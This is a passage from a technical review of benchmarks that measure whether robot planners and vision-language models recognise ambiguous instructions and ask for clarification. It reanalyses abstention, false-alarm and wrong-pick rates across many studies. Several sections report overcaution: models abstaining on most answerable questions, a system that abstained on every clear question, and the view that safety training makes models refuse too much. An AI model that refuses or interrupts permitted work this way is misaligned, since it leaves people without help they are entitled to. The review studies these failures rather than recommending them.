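The figures also don't show that the planners learned to tell clear instructions from unclear ones. Every instruction in RoboAbstention calls for abstention, so a planner that refuses everything scores 100%, and false alarms can't be measured. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, avoids this problem by pairing cases that call for abstention with cases that don't. It cites earlier findings that safety training can make models refuse too much to justify this design.

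AbstainEQA does include answerable questions, and Wu and colleagues used it to test three large models after telling them to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. They report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, and precision, the share of its abstentions that were correct. Because half the questions could be answered, these two figures determine the false-alarm rate:

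false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

Claude 4.5 had a recall of 86.49% and a precision of 60.91%, which gives 0.8649 × 0.3909 / 0.6091, or about 56%. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

| | Abstained when it should, standard prompt | Abstained when it should, told to abstain | False alarms, told to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.5% | 56% |
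| GPT-5 | 22.2% | 69.6% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.8% | 76.3% | 19% |
| People | n/a | 92.0% | 6% |

Claude 4.5 went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on more than half the questions it could have answered. GPT-5 abstained on far fewer answerable questions, but it still answered about three in ten questions it should have declined. The table combines all five kinds of unanswerable question, so the result for ambiguous referents alone could be better or worse.

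A model can also abstain for the wrong reason. In human checks of the explanations, Wu and colleagues found that Claude had identified the actual problem in 67.09% of its abstentions, Gemini in 78.14% and GPT-5 in 82.71%. An operator needs the correct reason because they would reply differently to "I can't see a vehicle" than to "I see two vehicles".

The most extreme case was a system that explores a building before it answers. With a detailed prompt on when to abstain, it reached 99.46% recall in a test with 184 clear and 184 unclear questions. Wu and colleagues' precision and accuracy figures imply that it also abstained on all 184 clear questions. This behaviour would look almost perfect under RoboAbstention's scoring.

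Wu and colleagues used examples to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain on unanswerable questions, and it then flagged 83.27% of them. It flagged the same share when they replaced the images with random ones, and a simple classifier that only counted words did about as well. The trained model had learned which phrasings usually call for abstention, so it responded with a question about which painting the user meant, even when the room had only one.

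Riedler and colleagues found the same trade-off in smaller models. Telling Qwen3-VL to ask when the referent was unclear raised the rate at which it asked for clarification from nearly zero to 44%. When they also altered the model's internal activations to encourage asking, the rate reached 92%. But this combination led the three models to ask about clear questions too, or to list several answers to them. On average they handled 59.0% of inputs properly, not much better than the 50% they would get by treating every question as ambiguous. Adding a classifier that first predicted whether a question was ambiguous raised the figure to 77.0%. So these models contain some of the information needed to decide when to ask, even when it doesn't affect their answers.

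### Models not yet tested

The benchmark's project page lists results for the same models as Yeke and colleagues' paper. The only Claude model is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and there are no results for any Gemini Pro model or for OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4, such as GPT-5.6. AbstainEQA's published results are older, and the newest models in them are GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*Seeing is not Enough* (2026) covers one of the missing models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with GPT-5.4 Mini and three others. It tests them on ambiguous questions about images and gives credit for a single answer only when exactly one object fits, so a model can't score well by treating every question as ambiguous. But the models answer questions rather than carry out instructions, and an answer may list every candidate. A newer planner could ask before acting much more often than 2.6% of the time, particularly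 if its prompt permits questions, but a useful measurement would need to mix clear instructions with ambiguous ones.

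## Asking models directly whether an instruction is ambiguous

A planner that picks up one of two red bowls may have overlooked the second bowl, or it may have noticed both and gone ahead because its prompt told it to act. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking a model whether an instruction is ambiguous. Because the model has no task to carry out and doesn't need to raise the problem unprompted, a wrong answer can't be due to a reluctance to ask. These tests also include clear instructions, so, unlike RoboAbstention, they can measure false alarms.

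A good score doesn't show that a robot would ask for clarification in practice. A model that identifies an instruction as ambiguous when questioned may still send the robot to the van without mentioning the pickup.

### The instructions in Ambi3D

*Open-Vocabulary 3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (Ding, Tang and Li, January 2026) introduced Ambi3D, a set of 22,081 instructions for 703 real indoor scenes. The scenes are 3D scans, so the question is whether an instruction is ambiguous in the whole room rather than in one camera image.

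The set has 10,480 clear instructions and 11,601 ambiguous ones. Of the ambiguous ones, 5,333 name a type of object that the room has several of, such as "the cup". Another 2,216 use an adjective that doesn't identify which object is meant, and 1,750 use a spatial phrase with the same problem. The remaining 2,302, about a fifth of the ambiguous instructions, have a clear object but an unclear verb, as in "adjust the pillow".

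GPT-4o turned 8,224 human-written questions about the rooms into commands and generated another 7,522 instructions meant to be ambiguous. Human experts wrote the other 6,335 instructions, which sound ambiguous but aren't, such as "the chair by the window" in a room with many chairs. These make it harder for a model to score well by labeling an instruction ambiguous whenever the room has several objects of the type named.

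Three annotators independently labelled each instruction while viewing the scan, and Ding and colleagues kept only those on which all three agreed. An instruction's source did not fully determine its label. Only 7,522 instructions were written to be ambiguous, but 11,601 were labelled ambiguous, so at least 4,079 of these came from the other two sources, where they make up at least 28% of the instructions.

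Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes borderline cases that a robot would still meet, such as a pickup that is only arguably "by" the wall. The scores don't cover those cases. Some of the remaining labels are also debatable. One published example, "Please open the kitchen cabinets", is labeled ambiguous because the kitchen has several cabinets, although many people would take the plural to mean all of them.

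### Detection and false alarms

Ding and colleagues first tested models that had not been trained on Ambi3D. In the prompt, they described the types of ambiguity and told the model to reply with 1 if the instruction was ambiguous and 0 if it was clear. They later revised the paper, adding models and changing some results.

Most of the untuned models strongly favoured one answer, either "ambiguous" or "clear". In the revised results, Robin3D, a language model adapted to 3D scenes, identified 7.0% of the ambiguities between objects of the same class and labelled 94.0% of the clear instructions as clear. LLaVA-Video, a model for answering questions about video, identified 90.4% of these ambiguities but labelled only 20.5% of the clear instructions as clear.

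LLaVA-Video flagged ambiguous instructions about 13 times as often as Robin3D, but it also flagged 79.5% of the clear ones. Robin3D flagged 6.0% of the clear instructions, almost the same as its rate for ambiguous ones.

Suppose an operator gives 1,000 instructions and 100 of them are ambiguous between objects of the same class. In the study by Nishikawa and colleagues, one in ten instructions also fitted several objects. At the rates above, the two models would do the following.

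| Per 1,000 instructions | Robin3D | LLaVA-Video |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions caught (of 100) | 7 | 90 |
| Clear instructions flagged (of 900) | 54 | 716 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Share of passed instructions that are ambiguous | 9.9% | 4.9% |

An alarm from either model is correct about one time in nine. Stopping at random would be correct one time in ten. In general, if p is the share of ambiguous instructions, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

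share of alarms that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

When d equals f, this reduces to p, and the alarm provides no information, however high the detection rate is. The two rates differ by one percentage point for Robin3D and by 10.9 for LLaVA-Video. LLaVA-Video is somewhat useful, because an instruction it passes is only half as likely to be ambiguous as an average one, but the operator would have to put up with about 800 interruptions.

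The first version of the paper reports results for five other 3D models. Four of them, like Robin3D, tended to label instructions as unambiguous. They identified between 9% and 19% of same-class ambiguities and correctly labeled between 81% and 93% of clear instructions. The fifth, LLaVA-3D, identified 59.6% of the ambiguities and correctly labeled 54.3% of the clear instructions.

LLaVA-3D did much better when the wording was vague. It caught 95.6% of the unclear adjectives and 91.0% of the unclear verbs, which a model can flag without counting objects. Cecchinato and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen3-VL, which recognized the ambiguity in every instruction that left the object out but in only a third of those that could refer to several objects of the same kind.

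Some of the lean towards "clear" may come from the scoring. When a model replied with text instead of a digit, a program searched the text for keywords and recorded the instruction as clear if it found none. The published procedure also searches for "clear" before "unclear", so if it matches parts of words, it would record "this instruction is unclear" as clear.

### Finding the candidates before judging

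Ding and colleagues also built a system, AmbiVer, that collects the candidates first and only then asks a VLM for a judgement. It was designed for rooms, but its four steps are easy to follow with "drive to the vehicle by the wall":

1. A parser splits the instruction into an action, a target and any attributes or relations. Here the target is "vehicle" and the relation is "by the wall".
2. The system selects about 100 frames from a video of the scene, taking a new one whenever the camera has moved or turned far enough. An object detector then searches each frame for the target.
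3. The system merges duplicates, because a van that appears in 40 frames produces 40 detections. It projects a line from the camera through each detection. Two detections count as the same object if their lines pass within 30 cm of each other at an angle of at most 60 degrees and their boxes are not too different in size. The system keeps up to six objects and the best picture of each.
4. Qwen3-VL, in its version with eight billion parameters, receives the parsed instruction, the pictures and a map of the scene from above. It returns a label, the type of ambiguity, an explanation and, if needed, a clarification question.

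The whole process takes about 7.5 seconds on one graphics card, which is acceptable for a robot that is standing still. Detection takes up most of that time.

Without training on Ambi3D, AmbiVer reached 66.2% accuracy in the paper's revised results. The first version reported 81.3%, so the method's benefit for an untrained model is uncertain.

Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned the competing models on about 20,000 of the instructions and tested them on 2,131 others, from 54 rooms that weren't in the training data. These models scored between 77% and 83%, and AmbiVer scored 84.8% on the same test set. The revised paper doesn't state whether AmbiVer was also trained for this result. The jump from 66.2% to 84.8% suggests it was, though the paper's first version described AmbiVer's slightly lower test score, 83.3%, as untrained. Either way, AmbiVer's lead over the best competitor is about two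 points, or roughly 40 of the 2,131 instructions.

The large gains from fine-tuning could mean that the models learned to count objects or that they learned cues in the wording. GPT-4o's prompt for same-class ambiguity forbade any distinguishing detail, while the experts deliberately added one to their clear instructions. A model could therefore learn that "the chair" is usually ambiguous and "the chair by the window" usually isn't, without looking at the room. Ding and colleagues checked that clear and ambiguous instructions have similar lengths, but this rules out only the simplest shortcut. Testing the models with random images, as Wu and colleagues did with theirs, would show whether these models rely on the wording.

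The first version of the paper also reports results for variants of AmbiVer with parts removed. Each variant's accuracy and F1 scores are enough to calculate how many ambiguous and how many clear instructions it flagged.

| Evidence available to the VLM | Ambiguous instructions flagged | Clear instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79% | 16% |
| Duplicates not merged | 25% | 4% |
| No map from above | 98% | 89% |
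| Map but no pictures of the objects | 43% | 20% |
| Instruction only | 58% | 50% |

Without merging, the system passes its six most confident detections to the VLM, and all six may show the same van. The VLM then never receives an image of the pickup, which would explain why this variant misses so many ambiguous instructions. Without the map, the VLM receives images of several vehicles but can't determine which are by the wall, and it flags nearly every instruction as ambiguous. The same VLM can therefore miss ambiguity or report too much of it, depending on what it is shown. Robin3D and LLaVA-Video may differ for similar reasons, although nobody has tested this.

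The sizes of these effects are doubtful because the revision lowered the full untrained system's score so much. The second and third rows differ by enough that the contrast probably still holds.

Even the full system misses some ambiguities between identical objects, such as several matching cups. It also sometimes flags clear instructions as ambiguous, such as "turn on the smallest monitor" when one monitor is plainly the smallest.

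### Listing every remaining candidate

A model can correctly answer "ambiguous" for the wrong reason. For example, it might miss the pickup by the wall but mistake a skip for a vehicle. A robot also needs to know which objects the instruction could refer to before it can ask "the van or the pickup?". *Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a benchmark of questions about pictures to test separately whether models can recognize that a question is ambiguous and whether they can locate every part of the picture it could refer to. Models at the time had difficulty with the benchmark.

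CandVG, a benchmark Inadumi and colleagues published in October 2026, tests the second ability as a conversation progresses. Each dialogue starts with a request such as "Can you pass me the drink?" and adds one question and answer at a time. After each turn, the model must draw a box around every object the request could still mean. The 1,249 dialogues provide 4,833 samples, of which 2,284 have several possible objects and 2,549 have only one. When people independently annotated the same dialogues, they agreed closely, with an F1 of about 0.94 on the samples with several possible objects.

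Larger models were better at locating a single object. Within the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy rose from 0.606 with 2 billion parameters to 0.819 with 27 billion. The F1 score for listing candidates rose from 0.410 to 0.494 at 4 billion parameters, then fell to 0.441 for the largest version.

Recall was lower than precision for all 18 models. Qwen3.5 27B had a precision of 0.838 and a recall of 0.326, so most of the objects it listed were true candidates, but it left out about two thirds of the true candidates.

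These scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of a hypothetical model that always names exactly one true candidate. If there are n true candidates, its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/n, so its F1 is 2/(n + 1). The table compares this model with Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5.6 Terra, one of two GPT-5.6 versions that shared the top score of 0.649.

| Remaining candidates | One correct box, always | Qwen3.5 27B | GPT-5.6 Terra |
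|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 7 or more | at most 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 |

Qwen3.5 27B's scores are close to the imaginary model's, so it seems to treat most requests for a list as requests for a single object. GPT-5.6 Terra's score barely changes with the number of candidates, so it must be naming more objects when more are possible. Over the whole benchmark, the imaginary model would score about 0.47, higher than 12 of the 18 models.

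### Committing too early and failing to narrow down

Inadumi and colleagues tracked three models over the first three turns of 1,234 dialogues. Qwen3.5 27B named too few objects from the first turn on, when the request was most ambiguous. This early commitment to few candidates is hard to notice if a test checks only the final answer. In 77.7% of cases where a new answer from the user ruled out an object, the model hadn't listed that object in the previous turn. It often ended up with the right object, but rarely by eliminating alternatives.

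Qwen3 VL 4B made the opposite mistake. It listed more of the true candidates at the start, with a recall of 0.538 across the samples with several candidates, but it didn't shorten its list as the user gave more detail. When only one object was still possible, it returned two or more boxes in 74.2% of samples. A robot that asked a question whenever its model returned several boxes would therefore ask unnecessarily in about three quarters of the cases the user had already settled. With Qwen3.5 27B, this would happen in 0.6% of those cases, but the robot would miss most of the real ambiguities.

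GPT-5.6 offers a better compromise between recall and extra boxes. Its Terra version had a recall of 0.599 and returned extra boxes in 8.3% of settled cases, while its Luna version had a recall of 0.617 and returned them in 15.3%.

Extra training for robotics can shift this balance in either direction. RynnBrain 8B and CosmosReason2 8B both add training in physical reasoning to Qwen3 VL. RynnBrain never returned more than one box in settled cases, but its F1 on lists was 0.356, compared with 0.454 for Qwen3 VL 8B. CosmosReason2 had an F1 of 0.478 on lists but returned extra boxes in 59.0% of settled cases.

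### Whether models miss the second object or leave it out

In one experiment, Inadumi and colleagues put the coordinates of all the true candidates in the prompt, so a model could score perfectly by copying them. InternVL3.5 4B's recall rose from 0.258 to 0.787. Most of its omissions therefore came from failing to find the objects or to draw accurate boxes around them.

Qwen3.5 27B's recall rose much less, from 0.326 to 0.491. It left out about half of the correct boxes even though they were in its prompt, so a failure to detect objects can't explain the omissions. Qwen3 VL 4B's recall fell from 0.538 to 0.470. The instruction to "select from these boxes" may be partly responsible, since it suggests that some of the boxes don't belong. A prompt that included a few wrong boxes would be a fairer test.

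Changing the instructions without adding any visual information also helped the larger models. Inadumi and colleagues told them to identify the kind of object, list every plausible one and then remove those that the conversation had ruled out. This raised recall by between 0.036 and 0.097 for the three open-weight models with 27 to 38 billion parameters, without lowering precision. Recall for Qwen3.5 27B rose from 0.326 to about 0.41. Since the models received no new visual information, they must already have been able to locate the additional objects. A shorter instruction to keep every plausible object until something ruled it out had a smaller effect. Among the models with four billion parameters, the step-by-step version helped only Qwen3 VL and made the other two worse.

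Abrini and Chetouani (2026), in *CLUE*, asked two of Google's Gemma 3 models whether instructions were ambiguous. The smaller model answered yes every time. The larger one was tested on 100 ambiguous and 100 clear instructions for real photographs. It flagged 75% of the ambiguous instructions and 79% of the clear ones as ambiguous, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Abrini and Chetouani then examined PaliGemma 2, a related model that can locate objects. Its attention maps show which parts of the picture it draws on most when it processes the words. In their example, the map for "the apple" has two peaks, one on each apple, while the map for "the red apple" has one. They trained a small network to detect ambiguity from such maps, leaving the model unchanged. The network's F1 score was 0.726 with maps from a middle layer and 0.596 with maps from the last layer they tried.

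This suggests that the model detects the second apple partway through and that the signal is weaker by the time it answers. But the signal isn't strong, since flagging every instruction would give an F1 score of about 0.66 on their data. After some training of the model itself, F1 reached 0.846 on the main test set. On the photographs, this version caught 87% of ambiguous instructions but also flagged 41% of clear ones. A trained network can also pick up traces that don't affect the model's own answers.

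Most of InternVL3.5 4B's omissions therefore occur because it doesn't detect the second object, and the same is probably true of many of AmbiVer's errors with identical cups. More views and a better detector should reduce these errors. Qwen3.5 27B more often fails to report objects that it can locate, and a better prompt partly corrects this. In tests by Yeke and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also failed to report duplicates that it could recognize. The cause is unknown for GPT-5.6, because Inadumi and colleagues didn't give it the correct boxes or try the alternative instructions on it.

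## Checking the chosen object against the one the speaker meant

To measure how often a robot picks the wrong object when it doesn't ask for clarification, a test must specify the one object the speaker meant by each ambiguous instruction. RoboAbstention and Ambi3D don't specify this, and only a few studies do.

### What guessing would achieve

If a description fits n objects and the speaker is equally likely to mean any of them, a robot that picks one without asking is wrong with probability (n − 1)/n, however it chooses. For example, always driving to the nearest vehicle is no more accurate than picking at random unless operators mean the nearest vehicle more often than the others.

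Speakers usually do mean some objects more often than others. Let pᵢ be the probability that the speaker means candidate i, and qᵢ the probability that the robot picks it. If the robot has no other clue to the speaker's choice, then

probability of a wrong pick = 1 − (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ)

Suppose the van is larger than the pickup and the robot picks the van 77% of the time, a bias like the one Testoni and colleagues measured. The robot is then wrong in 39% of cases if operators mean the van 70% of the time, and in 61% if they mean the pickup 70% of the time.

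Earlier conversation can help much more than size or position, but a robot that receives only the last sentence still has to guess.

### Finding the intended object in JAG-D

JAG-D has 480 items, each with a picture from a robot's viewpoint in a home, an instruction in Japanese, a preceding dialogue and a box around the intended object. Language models drafted the instructions and dialogues, and two native speakers reviewed and corrected them. The instruction is ambiguous in 232 items.

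Cecchinato and colleagues gave the eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL two tasks. In one, it judged whether an instruction was ambiguous. In the other, it drew a box around the object, using either the instruction alone or the instruction and the dialogue. The model could not ask questions in the second task, so it had to pick an object even when the instruction was ambiguous. The table shows the results. The instruction-only figures for the four types of ambiguity are the scores with dialogue minus the reported gains.

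| Instruction | Items | Judged ambiguous | Intended object found, instruction alone | Intended object found, with dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of one kind | 58 | 32.8% | 55.2% | 62.1% |
| Several objects sharing an attribute | 55 | 54.5% | 52.7% | 67.3% |
| Pronoun | 61 | 96.7% | 21.3% | 63.9% |
| Omitted noun | 58 | 100% | 24.1% | 84.5% |
| All ambiguous | 232 | 71.6% | 37.9% | 69.4% |
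| Clear | 248 | 5.6% | 87.5% | 87.9% |

When the picture contained several objects of one kind, the model missed the intended one in 45% of items, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two candidates. With only 58 items, chance alone could move the result by about 13 points in either direction, so the difference means little. Cecchinato and colleagues don't report how many candidates each picture contains. If there were often three or more, the model did better than guessing.

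Some of these misses come from badly drawn boxes rather than wrong picks. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box around the right mug fails if it is more than twice the mug's size, and a box around two neighbouring mugs will usually fail too. The model missed 12.5% of clear items, where only one object fits. If box errors are equally common when there are several mugs, the model chose the intended mug in about 63% of cases (55.2/87.5), and its wrong-pick rate was about 37% rather than 45%.

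This matters even more for weaker models. GLIP and MDETR, two older grounding models, missed about 60% of the clear items when given the instruction alone, so their misses on ambiguous items are weak evidence of how they handle ambiguity.

Pronouns and omitted nouns led to far more misses, 79% and 76%, presumably because "take it" could refer to almost anything in view. But Qwen3-VL almost always recognized these instructions as ambiguous. A robot could run the recognition test first and ask a question whenever the result was "ambiguous". If the two kinds of error are independent, this robot would go to the wrong place without asking on under 3% of instructions with pronouns, but on about 30% of those that fit several objects of one kind (0.672 × 0.448). The published results don't show whether the errors are independent.

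The recognition rates also depend heavily on the prompt. The rates in the table come from an English prompt with worked examples. Without those examples, the model recognized only 6.9% of the cases with several objects of one kind. A Japanese prompt without examples raised this to 56.9%, but the model then also flagged 16.9% of the clear instructions.

### What the dialogue adds

With the dialogue, Qwen3-VL identified the intended object in 35 more of the 58 items where the noun was omitted, but in only four more of the 58 items where the scene had several objects of the same kind. Cecchinato and colleagues conclude that dialogue helps much less when the ambiguity comes from the scene than when it comes from the wording.

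The comparison may exaggerate the difference. A quarter of the ambiguous items have a dialogue written to leave the referent unclear. In one example, the user and robot discuss two white mugs standing side by side, and the user then asks for "the mug", so no listener could tell which one is meant. Cecchinato and colleagues don't report how many of these dialogues belong to each type of ambiguity. If many of them involve several objects of one kind, the small gain partly reflects items that nobody could solve.

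Further tests show that the model used the content of the dialogues. When Cecchinato and colleagues replaced each dialogue with an unrelated one, accuracy on ambiguous items fell from 69.4% to 37.9%, the same as with no dialogue. Shuffling the turns lowered accuracy only to 64.7%.

Keeping only the robot's turns gave 66.4%, compared with 60.8% for only the user's turns. In one published example, the robot describes a black rectangular device and asks whether it is the right item, and the user confirms. The robot in the dialogue has therefore already identified the object before the instruction comes. A real robot would have to do this itself, so the gains show how useful a good conversation is once it has taken place.

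### Planners that lose track of the object

In JAG-D the model only has to find an object. *REI-Bench* (Jiang, Zhou and Yang, 2025) tested whether planners still choose the right object when they also have to work out a series of actions. The planners were language models that controlled a simulated household robot and received the scene as text. Each task had a conversation followed by an instruction, such as to heat an object and put it somewhere.

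Jiang and colleagues wrote each task at three levels of vagueness. At the clearest level, the instruction names the object, such as "potato". At the next, the instruction uses a vague phrase like "the heated one", but the conversation still names the object. At the vaguest level, the conversation names the object only when first mentioning it. An attentive reader could usually still work out what the user means, so the test measures failures to use context more than true ambiguity.

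The table gives the share of tasks in which the planner failed to identify the intended object.

| Model | Object named | Vague instruction | Vague instruction and conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.1% | 37.0% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6% | 38.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 28.6% | 40.8% | 57.8% |

These rates are upper limits on wrong picks, because they include plans that leave out the intended object without substituting another. Jiang and colleagues call all such failures "object omission". They count a failure as an "execution error" if the planner identifies the right object but gets the actions wrong.

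As the wording grew vaguer, GPT-4o-mini's execution errors fell from 47.9% to 29.5% of tasks, because more of its plans had the wrong object and those plans can't count as execution errors. Among plans with the right object, 52% failed at the clearest level and 55% at the vaguest, so vague wording mostly affected this model's choice of object.

Adding the conversation helped with vague instructions but slightly hurt with clear ones. At the vaguest level, it reduced Llama 3.1's rate of failing to identify the object from 85.1% of tasks to 53.9%. When the instruction named the object, it raised the failure rate from 17.2% to 22.6%, probably because the conversation mentioned other objects too.

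Jiang and colleagues reduced these failures by having the model rewrite the instruction clearly before planning. At the vaguest level, Llama's failure rate fell from 53.9% to 40.1%. The model could therefore resolve some references that it didn't resolve while planning. All the models are from 2024 and most are small, so current planners may well have lower error rates.

### Naming objects beforehand

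People can avoid some ambiguous descriptions by giving objects names. In Nishikawa and colleagues' system, the user shows the robot a single object and says its name, for example "RainbowPup". The robot stores four pictures of the object from different angles. When a later instruction uses the name, the robot looks for the object that best matches the pictures.

The team tested this in simulation on the 300 instructions they had collected from volunteers, replacing the descriptions with names. For the 51 ambiguous instructions, successes rose from 16 (31.4%) to 32 (62.7%). Nishikawa and colleagues describe this as an increase of 31%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points, and the success rate actually doubled.

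Only part of this gain comes from removing ambiguity. Success on the clear instructions also rose, from 62.2% to 71.1%, apparently because names were easier for the system to extract than descriptions and because it could match objects to stored pictures. Of the 51 ambiguous instructions, 24 also described the object wrongly, a problem that using a name fixes too.

The 35 failures without names don't give a wrong-pick rate either. In 13 of the 51 cases, the system failed to extract the right phrase from the instruction, so it could have failed even with one object on the table. The team also didn't ask the volunteers which objects they had meant. An annotator guessed, and where the guess was wrong, a correct choice may have counted as a failure.

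On a real robot arm, the system completed 9 of 20 tasks with names. The team didn't run the same tasks without names, so this result doesn't show whether naming helped.

Naming objects suits a household where people use the same mug every day. It would help less in a yard, where the operator may need to refer to a vehicle that arrived ten minutes ago. The system also couldn't tell two identical white vans apart, since it recognizes named objects by their appearance.

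### From wrong picks to an overall error rate

The error rate over all instructions also depends on how many of them are ambiguous, so it is a product of three shares:

share of all instructions that end in a silent wrong pick = a × s × w

Here a is the share of instructions that are ambiguous, s is the share of those that the robot answers with a silent pick, and w is the share of those picks that are wrong. Published figures can fill in all three. Hatori's team reported that 21% of instructions were ambiguous. The planners tested by Yeke and colleagues abstained on 2.6% of ambiguous instructions, which leaves 97.4%. Qwen3-VL missed the intended object in 45% of the JAG-D items with several objects of one kind. The result is

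0.21 × 0.974 × 0.45 ≈ 0.092

or about nine wrong objects per 100 instructions.

This example shows how the calculation works but doesn't estimate any real system's error rate. The 21% comes from a program's near-ties on boxes of household goods, the 97.4% includes plans that include announcing the choice, and the 45% includes badly drawn boxes. The result is also sensitive to each figure. Replacing the 21% with the 10% of instructions that fitted several objects in the study by Nishikawa and colleagues lowers the result to about 4%.

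Even better figures from separate studies couldn't be multiplied directly, because w has to be measured on the instructions the robot doesn't ask about. Suppose half of the ambiguous instructions fit two objects and half fit five, and a robot asks about all those that fit five. Its guesses on the rest are wrong half the time, so 25% of ambiguous instructions end at the wrong object. In a separate test where it had to guess every time, its wrong-pick rate would be 65%. Multiplying that by the 50% of instructions it doesn't ask about would give 32.5% instead of the correct 25%.

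The formula also leaves out errors on clear instructions. If the robot in the worked example got 12.5% of these wrong, as Qwen3-VL did in JAG-D, it would make another ten errors per 100 instructions.

In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) measured all three shares on the same material, although without a robot or pictures. They turned an existing collection of shopping dialogues into a game in which a customer asks about an item using a phrase such as "that jacket". Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, received the conversation and a list of the items the customer might mean, with details such as brand, price and position but not colour. Its prompt described it as a shopping assistant and didn't mention identifying items or asking questions.

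Of the 2,483 requests, 782 (31.5%) were ambiguous. The model picked an object for 73.9% of the ambiguous requests without asking a question. About 70% of these picks were wrong, which amounts to 52.0% of the ambiguous requests and 16.4% of all requests.

The scoring makes both the 73.9% and the 70% uncertain. The program that turned free-text replies into choices assigned the first item on the list to any reply that didn't contain an item's number, and it read a price of $179.99 as a choice of item 99. The scoring also counted replies that ended in an offer, such as adding the jeans to the customer's cart, as questions, even if the model had already assumed which jeans the customer meant. In a smaller set of requests, 234 of the 368 opening replies counted as questions were offers or follow-ups of this kind, and only six asked which item the customer meant. The true share of silent picks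 is therefore probably higher than 73.9%.

A simpler version of the test avoids most of this. When Khebour and Krishnaswamy told the same model to answer immediately, it chose the wrong item for 66% of the ambiguous requests, judging by the accuracies they report for different groups of requests. Random guessing among three items would be wrong about as often.

The customer's intention is also unknown for about half of the ambiguous requests. For 20%, a program chose the intended item at random, and for another 32%, it took the first of two items that were still possible after the later conversation. The shopping assistant did only slightly better when a later turn identified a single item, choosing correctly 32.9% of the time compared with 28.9% for the other ambiguous requests. That difference could be due to chance, so uncertainty about the customers' intentions probably doesn't explain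 most of the errors.

Requiring the model to ask one question before answering helped far more. It then chose the right item in 66% of the ambiguous requests, up from 34% when it answered immediately.

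## Testing models that turn instructions straight into movement

Unlike the shopping assistant, a VLA responds to an instruction with movements rather than text. At every step, the model takes the instruction, what the camera has shown so far and the state of the arm, and returns the next action (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026, *ConflictVLA-Bench*). *Do What?* (Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) builds on a VLA in which each action is eight numbers. Seven set the speed of the arm's joints, and one opens or closes the gripper.

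The robot cannot use those eight numbers to ask which object the user means. The model could keep the arm still, but its training does little to teach this, because people usually record training data by carrying out a task from start to finish. When "pick up the bottle" could refer to either of two bottles, an ordinary VLA will therefore start moving, and will either choose one without asking or botch the movement.

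### A benchmark with a way to ask

In *ProGAL-VLA*, Darabi and Trivedi (2026) built a VLA that can request clarification by outputting a special symbol, the clarification token, instead of a movement. They also built a test for it, the Custom Ambiguity Benchmark, whose simulated scenes contain three to six objects, including blocks, mugs, bottles and fruit. One scene might have two red blocks, a blue block and a red apple. "Pick up the blue block" is clear, but "pick up the block" and "get the red one" each fit three objects.

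The benchmark has 1,200 clear and 1,200 ambiguous instructions. Darabi and Trivedi made the ambiguous ones by removing attributes from a description until it matched at least two objects. The model succeeds on a clear instruction if it picks up the right object without asking, and on an ambiguous one only if it outputs the token before picking anything up.

The new model decides when to ask by measuring how evenly its attention is spread over the objects. A language model first shortens the instruction to a goal such as "grasp red block". A detector lists the objects, and the system divides a total weight of 1 among them according to how well each matches the goal. It then calculates the entropy of the weights:

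H = −(α₁ ln α₁ + α₂ ln α₂ + … + αₙ ln αₙ)

The entropy of the weights, H, is 0 if one block gets all the weight and 0.69 if two blocks get half each. The system asks for clarification when H exceeds a set threshold. This method depends on the model giving similar weights to objects that fit the instruction equally well. If it splits the weight 0.9 to 0.1 between two identical blocks, H is only 0.33, and the system may act without asking.

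ProGAL-VLA asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous instructions and correctly carried out 89% of the clear ones. The figures for OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, were 9% and 74%. A false alarm on a clear instruction counts as a failure, so ProGAL-VLA raised false alarms on at most 11% of clear instructions. If one instruction in ten were ambiguous, at least 45% of its questions would be justified, compared with about one in nine of the alarms raised by the untuned models on Ambi3D.

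The comparison with OpenVLA is weak evidence about VLAs in general. Darabi and Trivedi trained their own model on the benchmark, but they trained OpenVLA only on LIBERO-Plus, a different set of tasks. They didn't train OpenVLA to know when to ask or give it any mechanism for dealing with ambiguity, so its 9% rate is unsurprising. A more useful comparison is with a version of ProGAL-VLA that skipped the training step for matching goals to objects. It asked on 42% of ambiguous instructions, so about half of the final rate depends on that step.

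Two of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Darabi and Trivedi give an AUROC of 0.81, which is the probability that the model is less certain about a random ambiguous instruction than about a random clear one. They also report that the model misclassifies 18% of one class at a threshold that classifies 95% of the other correctly. A detector with those rates would normally have an AUROC of at least (1 + 0.95 − 0.18)/2, or about 0.89, so 0.81 is possible only if the certainty scores have an unusual distribution. The test used apparently only eight new scenes, and nobody else has published results on the benchmark.

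The benchmark also doesn't measure how often a model picks the wrong block. ProGAL-VLA acted on about 19% of the ambiguous instructions, and the scoring counts every such action as a failure, whichever block the model took.

### What the scene gives away

When a vision-language-action model (VLA) doesn't ask which object is meant, its choice depends partly on whether it uses the words of the instruction at all. Much of the evidence on this comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, such as putting a can of soup in a basket.

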